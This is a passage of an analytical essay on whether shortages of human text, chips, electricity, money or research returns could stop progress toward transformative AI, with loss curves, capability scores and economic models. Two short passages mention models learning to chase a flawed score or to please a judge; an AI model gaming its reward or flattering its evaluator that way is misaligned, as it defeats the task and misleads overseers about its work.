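That experiment mostly threw away the human text after the first generation, which no sensible developer would do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each generation adds to the original data instead of replacing it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data adds the same amount of error every generation, so the total grows without limit as 1 + 1 + 1 + …. If the data accumulates, the total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. Real language models are much more complicated, but they found the same pattern when they trained small ones.

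Synthetic text can be worse training data than human text even when it doesn't cause collapse. Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025). The synthetic data that worked best was web text rephrased by a model. When there was plenty of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds natural text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on natural text, and models trained on textbook-style passages that a model had written from scratch did notably worse on many kinds of text. Rephrasing makes human text go further, but it still requires human text to rephrase.

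Synthetic data is more promising where a computer can check the result. If a model writes a thousand solutions to a mathematics problem, a checker can discard the wrong ones, and the rest may be better than anything in the model's training data. The checker adds information the model didn't have. This is why Villalobos and colleagues thought synthetic data most promising in mathematics, programming and games, and were unsure whether the benefit would spread to ordinary prose.

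### Pictures, private messages and paid writers

Other existing data would help less than its volume suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the images on the web are equivalent to 300 trillion text tokens, and all the video to 1,350 trillion. Social media and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens of text that search engines cannot reach. Using that text would seriously breach privacy, much of it is of poor quality, and rival companies own different parts. Even obtaining all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

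When data use grows 2.4-fold a year, any fixed stock runs out quickly, and one ten times as large would last only 2.6 years longer. Developers could instead pay people to write new text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They reasonably dismiss this as a way to supply general training text. Paying experts for small amounts of material on particular skills makes more sense.

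Scientific instruments, markets and users keep producing new data too, and a model that acts in the world can learn from the results of its actions. Some of this data will never be available on the scale of the web, and data for training robots is also scarce. But developers don't have to keep multiplying their data by 2.4 every year, so the main question is how much they can achieve with less data.

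### Learning from success and failure

Reinforcement learning has weakened the case for a data wall more than any other substitute, because a model learns from its own attempts and needs only a checker that recognises success. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go entirely from games against itself. For language models, the checker can be a set of software tests, a known answer or a program that verifies proofs. The model can produce as many attempts as needed, but good problems with reliable checkers are scarce.

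Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show how much this achieved. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. So if two models have the same loss but very different abilities, the difference must come from somewhere else. 机器之心 lists the losses next to each model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

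| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 was hardly better than GPT-4o at predicting text, yet it scored 22 points higher. That gap is larger than the 16 points between Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, and the company's strongest model in November. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. These models made large advances while pretraining barely improved, so the premise that progress needs ever more human text is false, at least over a year or two.

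Broader evidence is consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change came at about the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. According to a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, which would make sense if the same new method caused both speedups, but the pattern doesn't show how long the faster pace can last.

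Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of its MAI-Thinking-1 model for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". On such a curve, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps by the same factor. For example, if going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds five points to a score, the next five points require 4,000 steps in total and the five after that require 8,000. The curve has no maximum, but developers may not be able to afford the compute for further gains.

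Weak checkers are a more serious problem. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of task environments, and Kaplan warns that a scoring mistake in even one of them can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing the task. More training then makes the fault worse.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) go furthest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They find it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. This is their judgement rather than a measured result. If they are right, reaching that level would require no more human text.

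### The loss curves of 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), released the company's loss figures on 22 November as part of a proposal to use loss in setting common limits on AI. No leading company had published such a record before. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 if the model gave it 50% and 2.3 if it gave it 10%. The average over a long text is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity.

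GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 therefore means it typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, has a loss of 0.761, or about 47%, and an unreleased model has reached 0.732, or 48%.

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models was almost flat for years, then began to fall quickly. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend show the loss falling 4 to 10 times as fast as before, according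 to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Within the first few months of 2026, pretraining loss was falling faster than ever, although an observer who had these figures at the end of 2025 could easily have concluded that pretraining had stalled.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve on 4 December. The loss was 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 and 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, where it stayed for three successive models. It was down to 0.250 by April 2026, and an unreleased model reached 0.225 in November. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year up to April 2026 and about 0.043 a year after that. This comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because the last point is an internal model and the earlier ones are public releases. The best public model, Fable 5.2, is at 0.237.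 METR's researchers also see a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026, but a less distinct one than at OpenAI.

The acceleration may mean that better methods and data are now arriving faster than before. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply all the delayed improvements together and use compute that had been waiting for them. In that case, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying pace than the recent rate. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.057 a year, little more than a third of the recent rate.

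The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code might do better on it without being much better at anything else. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the company did not correct for that, the figures would understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This could make the curve look too flat in the early years, but it would not explain a sudden fall in 2026.

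Delayed research probably explains much of OpenAI's jump. It accounts for both the flat years and the steep fall. It also fits Anthropic's smoother curve, since Anthropic's loss was still falling while OpenAI's hardly moved. The jump is less likely to be purely an artefact, because a second company's loss also fell on different text.

The capability indexes are also puzzling because they show no matching break in 2026. As a possible explanation, three METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning. Progress in that skill could have raised test scores while the loss stayed flat, which may be why the later drop in loss did not produce a sudden jump in measured ability.

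The published curves don't show how much of the text was new, repeated or synthetic, so they aren't enough to determine which substitute worked. But the loss was still falling in November 2026, and Villalobos and colleagues had thought the text might run out as early as that year.

### Where feedback stays scarce

A shortage of human text is best seen as increasing the compute developers need. They can use the extra compute to train longer on the same text, generate and filter new text, or let models practise. For mathematics and much of programming, the increase looks modest, because a computer can check millions of answers.

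Many valuable skills have no such checker. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived. The exception was a programming test that gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on those conditions, and Epoch AI suggests this may be why the pace of progress there did not change. If so, reinforcement learning mostly improves what developers train for, and progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are hard to check either.

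Feedback is scarcest for decisions that are made only once and whose results come late. A company that made a thousand five-year investments would wait five years for the results and still not know how the alternatives would have turned out. Diplomacy, raising children and choosing a line of research pose the same difficulty. Developers can ask people or other models to judge such decisions in advance, but a model trained on those judgements may learn to please the judge and will inherit the judge's mistakes.

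Some human diplomats and investors become very good at their work despite getting little feedback, so these skills are not impossible to learn. A machine that learned as efficiently as they do could manage with the same amount, and many copies of it could share what each one learned. Until such a machine exists, progress in these areas will probably be slower and depend more on how well skills carry over from work that a computer can check. Experimental science lies in between, because an experiment can settle a question as firmly as a proof checker can, but it may take months and cost millions.

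## Whether chips, electricity and money run out

Most substitutes for human text use extra compute, so a shortage of text increases the need for chips, electricity and money. Physics limits how good a chip can get, industry can make and power only so many chips at once, and spending on them can't exceed the world economy's output.

### Whether chips have stopped improving

The best-known argument from physics comes from Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a blog post of December 2025. Tim Dettmers is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works on running large models on small machines. He complains that people discuss superintelligence and scaling laws as if they were philosophical thought experiments. In a passage that *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025) reproduces, he traces the mistake to a failure to see that "computation is physical". His argument has four steps:

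1. Steady progress in AI needs exponentially growing resources.
2. Better chips used to supply much of that growth at little extra cost.
3. Chips have nearly stopped improving, because moving data takes too much time and energy.
4. Further progress will therefore soon become unaffordable.

Dettmers expected only one or two more years of scaling.

*The End of the AGI Illusion* (2025), a blog summary of the post, quotes him as saying that "linear progress needs exponential resources", and few researchers dispute this. Suppose the last ten points on a test cost $1 billion and the next ten need ten times the compute. They will cost $10 billion at the same prices, but only $1 billion if chips become ten times cheaper in the meantime. So the cost of further progress depends heavily on whether chips keep improving.

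A chip does its arithmetic in one place and stores most of its numbers in another, so it has to move data between the two. Smaller transistors reduce the energy needed for arithmetic but do little to shorten the trip to memory, and sending a bit along a wire takes more energy the longer the wire is. Engineers reduce this data movement by using each number many times once it has been fetched. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations but requires reading only 2n² numbers. If n is 1,000, that is about 1,000 operations for each number read.

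This works well in training, when the chip handles many tokens together, but badly when a model writes an answer for a single user. The chip then has to fetch the parameters again for every token, and each time it does only about two operations per parameter.

Recent hardware gives Dettmers some support. One generation of AI chips was marketed as a 30-fold improvement over the previous one. According to *The Reticle Limit* (Anderson, 2026), removing a one-time accounting trick cuts that gain to about 18-fold, and the underlying hardware improved by only 47%.

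Some of the other ways to speed up chips will run out. Chips have become faster partly by working with shorter numbers, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. Starting from 16 bits, only four halvings are possible before a single bit is left. Still, improving by 47% a generation would make hardware nearly seven times better after five generations.

### The replies, and the forecast a year later

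Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, replied within days. He argued, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, that models answering users often use less than 10%, and that better software could put much of the rest to use. Fu added that the models of late 2025 were trained on older chips, so they did not yet show what the newest and largest clusters could produce.

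Unused capacity leaves limited room for growth in training. Raising utilization from 20% to a perfect 100% would multiply useful training compute by five, little more than a year's growth at the fourfold yearly pace of the early 2020s. There is more room for gains in running models for users. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The difference is the kind of gain Fu had in mind.

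Dettmers has since found large gains of this kind himself, by moving less data. *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, 2026) describes software that stores a model at 1.5 bits per parameter instead of 16, which cuts the memory it needs to about a tenth. The software can fit a model with 125 billion parameters, which would fill 250 gigabytes at 16 bits, onto the 24-gigabyte graphics card of an ordinary desktop computer. When Dettmers and Fu debated their essays on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026, they disagreed about AGI but agreed that AI agents were already very useful.

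Dettmers forecast that scaling would last until December 2026 or December 2027. The earlier date has arrived, and progress has not stopped. Pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a record at the time and above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Scaling could still end in December 2027, but nothing in 2026 suggests that it will.

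He may still be right about the chips. Companies got most of their extra compute in 2026 by buying more chips rather than better ones. If hardware improves slowly from now on, the pace of AI will depend more on factories, power stations and budgets.

### How much room physics leaves

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2024, draws 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation takes 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is over 200 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. The room for improvement is much smaller than that, because a multiplication erases many bits, a reliable chip needs a wide margin above random noise, and the wires use energy too. Conventional chips could stop improving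 long before they approach Landauer's limit.

The human brain is better evidence of what physics allows, because it shows that human intelligence can run on about 20 watts. An H100, with its share of cooling and other equipment, can draw 1,700 watts.

A machine can also be bigger and use more energy than a brain. Evolution had to fit the brain into a skull and feed it on what a hunter-gatherer could find, whereas a data centre can fill a field. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a LessWrong discussion of an earlier essay by Dettmers, makes this point. One commenter there adds that his analysis would be more reasonable as a case against whole brain emulation, a detailed working copy of a brain, than against AGI.

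The strict definition of AGI allows a machine to cost up to $25 an hour. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, $25 buys about 360 kilowatts for an hour, as much power as 18,000 human brains use. A machine could therefore be thousands of times less efficient than a brain and still meet that price, although chips would take up much of the $25.

A defender of Dettmers can answer that nobody knows how to manufacture anything like a brain, so its efficiency may be out of reach for industry. That is true today, but the argument for "never" only works if it stays true for every kind of hardware. In the comments on the December 2025 post, a reader called dirk bruere asked why Dettmers had left out analogue devices such as memristors, electronic parts that store a value and compute with it in the same place. Such devices might fail, but they address the problem Dettmers considers decisive, the difficulty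 of moving data.

### How much industry can build

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether the compute used in training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, an increase similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The study also estimated how large a run each of the main constraints would allow on its own.

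| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within training | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

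The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, the chips needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would require about 200 times as much as Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts. The United States generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023. Supplying a little over 1% of that to one customer would be a hard engineering job, but it is far from a physical limit.

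AI computing capacity has kept growing quickly since the study. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is slower than during the surge of 2023. The total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. This rate is higher because the average includes the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will slow towards the same rate.

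Single suppliers now deliver chips on the scale discussed in the study. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If shipments grew 2.5-fold a year, Broadcom alone would ship the equivalent of more than 300 million a year by 2030. The size of the largest data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024.

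Developers have not yet used this hardware for training runs as large as Epoch AI projected. Fourfold yearly growth from Llama 3.1 would have brought the largest runs to about 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026, but most of the Claude models released that year used less than a tenth of that. Companies evidently found better uses for some of their compute, such as experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. So the study's estimate of what is feasible by 2030 looks sound, but perhaps nobody will want to train a model that large.

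It is less clear which shortage will come first. Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips. In March 2026 Dylan Patel, who runs the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, argued that the bottleneck was moving from power and data centres to chip making. According to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), he expects the limit by 2030 to be the supply of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and their supply could limit new AI compute to about 200 gigawatts a year.

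That cap is still so high that running one year's output of chips would take more than 40% of the electricity the United States now generates, so power could easily become the bottleneck again. ASML can also raise the cap by building more machines, though its suppliers would need years to expand.

AI developers need the same limited supply of chips to serve customers and to do research. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer that sells more tokens has less compute left for training, unless it can outbid other users of chips. The leading labs have room to do that, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Once they have taken over the rest, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

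### The latency wall

Even with unlimited chips and power, a training run could not grow without limit in a fixed time, because parts of training have to happen in order. This is the last constraint in the table, and Epoch AI calls it the *latency wall*. It arises in five steps:

1. Developers feed the model a batch of text, which passes through the model's layers one after another. Each layer has to wait for the one before it.
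2. The computer then works back through the layers in reverse to calculate how to change each parameter.
3. The next batch can start only after those changes, so every batch takes some minimum time, however many chips share the work.
4. Larger batches reduce the number of rounds, but above a critical size, more text in a batch adds little to what the model learns from it.
5. A larger model needs more text and therefore more rounds, until the rounds no longer fit into the time available.

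Suppose each batch takes at least a fifth of a second and the largest useful batch is 60 million tokens. A nine-month training run could then process about 118 million batches, or 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 350 trillion parameters, which takes 6 × (3.5 × 10¹⁴) × (7 × 10¹⁵), or about 1.5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Buying more chips would not make it possible to train a larger model in nine months.

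These numbers are only illustrative, but the result falls within Epoch AI's range. The bottom of that range is 15 times the largest run it thought feasible by 2030. Difficulties start with smaller runs. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes how moving data between chips makes them less efficient as runs grow past about 10²⁸ FLOP.

The wall is also easier to move than it sounds. In the example, halving the minimum time per batch or doubling the length of the run allows twice as much text and a model twice as large, so the largest possible run grows fourfold. The speed of light sets a minimum delay, but light crosses a 300-metre building in a millionth of a second. Much of today's delay comes from networks and software, which engineers can improve. The wall also limits only the size of a single training run, not how much developers learn from each run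 or how many finished models they put to work.

### How long spending can keep growing

Money is a tighter constraint than physics, at least for the next decade. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling each year, it would exceed world output in 2032.

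Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects AI investment as a whole to add up to more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade. If that sum covers 2026 to 2030 and spending rises by half each year, 2026 spending would be about $760 billion, or about 0.6% of the world's roughly $120 trillion output. The table shows how long different growth rates could last from that starting point if world output grows 5% a year, including inflation.

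| Yearly growth of AI investment | Passes 5% of world output | Passes 100% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2032 | 2041 |
| 100% | 2030 | 2034 |
| 150% | 2029 | 2032 |

The last row uses Genewein and colleagues' estimate that hardware spending grows 2.5-fold a year. The starting figure is rough, but doubling it would bring the dates in that row forward by only about a year.

The share of world output spent on AI has to stop rising at some point, and from then on spending on AI can grow only as fast as the economy does. Even a 5% share would be extraordinary. The world puts about a quarter of its output into investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories, so AI would take a fifth of all investment.

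Spending can keep up with rapid compute growth only if AI itself makes the economy grow much faster, so that a constant share of output buys rapidly growing amounts of compute. But an economy growing at 30% a year, for example, would already have met the strictest growth definition of transformative AI. Limited money therefore means that compute growth will slow unless AI starts to transform the economy by roughly the early 2030s, not that AI will fail to transform it.

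### Nesov's slowdown

In *Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post, Nesov (2025) calculates how sharp the slowdown would be. The computing power of the leading training system rises about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year, from the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 to the one planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Cheaper compute accounts for only about 1.4-fold a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

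A leading training system cost $4 to $5 billion in 2024 and, on Nesov's estimate, $22 to $28 billion in 2026. At the same rate of growth, it would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov calls borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably can't happen unless AI has become far more capable by then. Once spending stops growing, compute grows only because each dollar buys 1.4 times as much every year. A tenfold increase then takes almost seven years, compared with under two when compute grows 3.55-fold a year. Nesov therefore expects growth to be three to four times slower after 2027 to 2029. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase from 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

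Commenters on the post argued that compute could grow somewhat faster than this forecast. Chip makers earn very high profits, and competition could cut the price of a data centre by 30 to 60%. Nesov replied that even a 60% cut would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter started from the supply of chips instead of budgets. If factories raise output by 30% a year and each chip improves by 20%, compute grows 1.56-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years. Both forecasts describe a similar slowdown in which compute keeps growing.

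Construction times delay the effects of any change in spending. Epoch AI estimates that expanding the power supply rapidly takes three to five years from the decision to build, and the most recent US power stations above 3 gigawatts took about five. Data centres ordered in 2026 will therefore keep adding compute for several years, even if investors cut spending in 2027. One commenter on Nesov's post expected a slowdown in compute by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032, because researchers need time to make full use of the machines they already have. The delay also hurts developers in a boom, because they must commit money to a 2030 system long before they know what the models of 2028 can do.

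Nesov suspected in spring 2025 that reinforcement learning might only bring out abilities the pretrained model already had. At the time, it had shown little success outside competition mathematics and coding. Progress since then makes that limit much less likely. That progress also makes AI more likely to earn enough to postpone the slowdown, though it doesn't change the arithmetic of spending.

### Whether AI is paying its way

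The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. In November 2026 the panel concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*. Investment in chips and data centres has surpassed earlier booms, but the panel found no sign of AI's benefits in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. It also judged that scaling was running short of good data and had made the best models too expensive. It still expected progress to continue, with smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning taking over from scaling.

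Investors had doubts too. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip shares lost about a quarter of its value that October and November. The panel had noted that Nvidia produced more than 15% of the US stock market's gains in 2025, so the market could fall a long way if investors lost confidence.

The writer Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion of annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic combined by July 2026, more than professional forecasters had expected by the end of the year. Customers were clearly willing to pay for AI, whether or not it had raised their own profits yet.

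These facts are compatible, because revenue can grow very fast and still lag behind investment. Equipment that costs $760 billion, lasts five years and has to return 10% a year must bring in about $200 billion annually, before electricity and staff costs. If the labs use a quarter of it, their share is about $50 billion a year, which sales of $100 billion could cover. But each later year of investment adds another annual cost, usually a larger one. The labs' revenue therefore has to keep growing about as fast as investment, and a single bad year could make lenders cautious.

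A crash could therefore plausibly start the slowdown early, but it would be poor evidence that transformative AI will never come. The Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002 and took until 2015 to regain its peak, but internet use kept growing throughout. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology in history. Lower prices hurt companies that borrowed to build data centres, but they make it easier for everyone else to use AI.

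### Which of these limits could last

Shortages of power stations, chip factories and money only slow AI progress, and the shortage of money eases as the economy grows. Some other limits are absolute. Chips can't do useful work more than 100% of the time, signals can't travel faster than light, and spending on AI can't exceed world output. But each of these limits restricts only one source of progress, so it would stop AI permanently only if every other source failed too.

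The strongest case for "never" combines Dettmers's argument with Nesov's. Suppose chips stop getting cheaper and spending grows only with the economy, at 3% a year after inflation. A tenfold increase in compute would then take about 78 years. Suppose also, for illustration, that the yearly chance of transformative AI is 3% at the recent pace of 3.55-fold growth and falls in proportion to the rate at which compute multiplies. Nesov's slowdown alone would cut that chance to about 0.8% a year. If the slowdown starts in 2029, the probability of arrival by 2100 drops from about 90% to just under half, though arrival is still certain in the long run.

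With chips at a standstill too, the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving falls to about 0.07%, below the 0.1% yearly risk, used earlier as an example, that civilisation permanently loses the ability to build it. On those numbers, the loss would come first in nearly 60% of futures. Limits on hardware and money could therefore make "never" the likelier outcome even if none of them makes transformative AI impossible.

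This calculation leaves out the large effect of better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithmic improvements have been cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and AI systems now help to find them. If that rate held, better algorithms would deliver the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute in a little over two years, even with no new chips. A sceptic who argues from a hardware slowdown to "never" also has to show that research will slow down.

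## Whether research gets harder faster than AI can speed it up

Better algorithms can make up for slow hardware only while researchers keep finding them, and in many fields discoveries now take more research effort than they used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, compared the pace of progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as at the beginning. Crop yields and medicine showed a similar pattern, and across the US economy the progress made per researcher halved about every 13 years.

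If AI research goes the same way, progress will fade once companies can no longer multiply their research staff. But AI could do the research itself, so a sceptic also has to argue that research gets harder faster than AI can speed it up.

### The return to research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a standard economic model to this race. "Software" here means the efficiency of algorithms, so software that is twice as good reaches the same ability with half the training compute. In its simplest version, the model is

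growth rate of S = k × R / S^(1/r)

where S is the level of software, R is the research effort and k is a constant. Doubling the effort doubles the pace, while dividing by S^(1/r) makes each further step harder. The number r, the return to research, is the ratio of the two effects. If effort grows just fast enough to keep progress steady, software doubles r times for each doubling of effort.

Chip density rose roughly two-million-fold (about 21 doublings) while research effort rose 18-fold (about four doublings), so r, the number of doublings in density per doubling of effort, was about 5. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research staff and the compute for experiments also roughly tripled. All of these growth rates are rough.

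Better AI can supply more research effort, whereas better chips did not automatically produce more chip researchers. Suppose AI does all the research and runs on a fixed stock of computers, so that software twice as good provides twice the effort. The table shows what happens if r is somewhat below or above 1.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Research needed for a doubling, compared with the last one | 2.69 times | 1.64 times |
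| Research effort, compared with the last doubling | 2 times | 2 times |
| Time needed, compared with the last doubling | 1.35 times | 0.82 times |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year | 53 years | 4.8 years |

At r = 1.4, infinitely many doublings would fit into 5.6 years, which cannot happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that such growth requires the time per loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. In practice, a model has to run experiments and train its successor before the successor can help. Genewein and colleagues think frictions usually bend this growth into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows how capable AI would be when growth levels off.

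At r = 0.7, there is no explosion, but software keeps doubling in quality indefinitely. Its growth rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, and that decline alone is too slow to prevent transformative AI forever. If the yearly chance of transformative AI starts at 3% in 2027 and falls in proportion to that growth rate, the chance that it arrives is about 25% by 2100 and approaches 100% in the long run.

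Progress may take so long that civilisation permanently loses the ability to build transformative AI before anyone builds it. At the 0.1% yearly risk of this loss used earlier as an example, that would happen in more than 60% of futures. But this assumes that the number of chips and human researchers never grows.

Weak returns would stop progress entirely only if software could not improve beyond some fixed level. Cunningham and colleagues note that some parts of software do have such a limit, including the use of idle chip capacity discussed earlier. But other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude, and the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold in seven years. Nobody has shown that software in general has a limit below the level needed for transformative AI.

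### Naam's case that the loop is weak

Ramez Naam, a novelist and technology forecaster known for an early prediction of cheap solar power, argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI's self-improvement loop "would need to be roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". His supporting points include that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, that impressive AI results bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, and that OpenAI's own data show a weak loop.

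Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to a model by Cunningham and colleagues, which measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their calibration, doubling the level of software adds about 4.5 points to an AI model's score. When r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if that 4.5-point gain also doubles research effort, which means about 15% more effort per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers little or no boost at that time. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated 1.4 to 2 times.

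| Increase in research effort over 16 points | Increase per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7.3 times |

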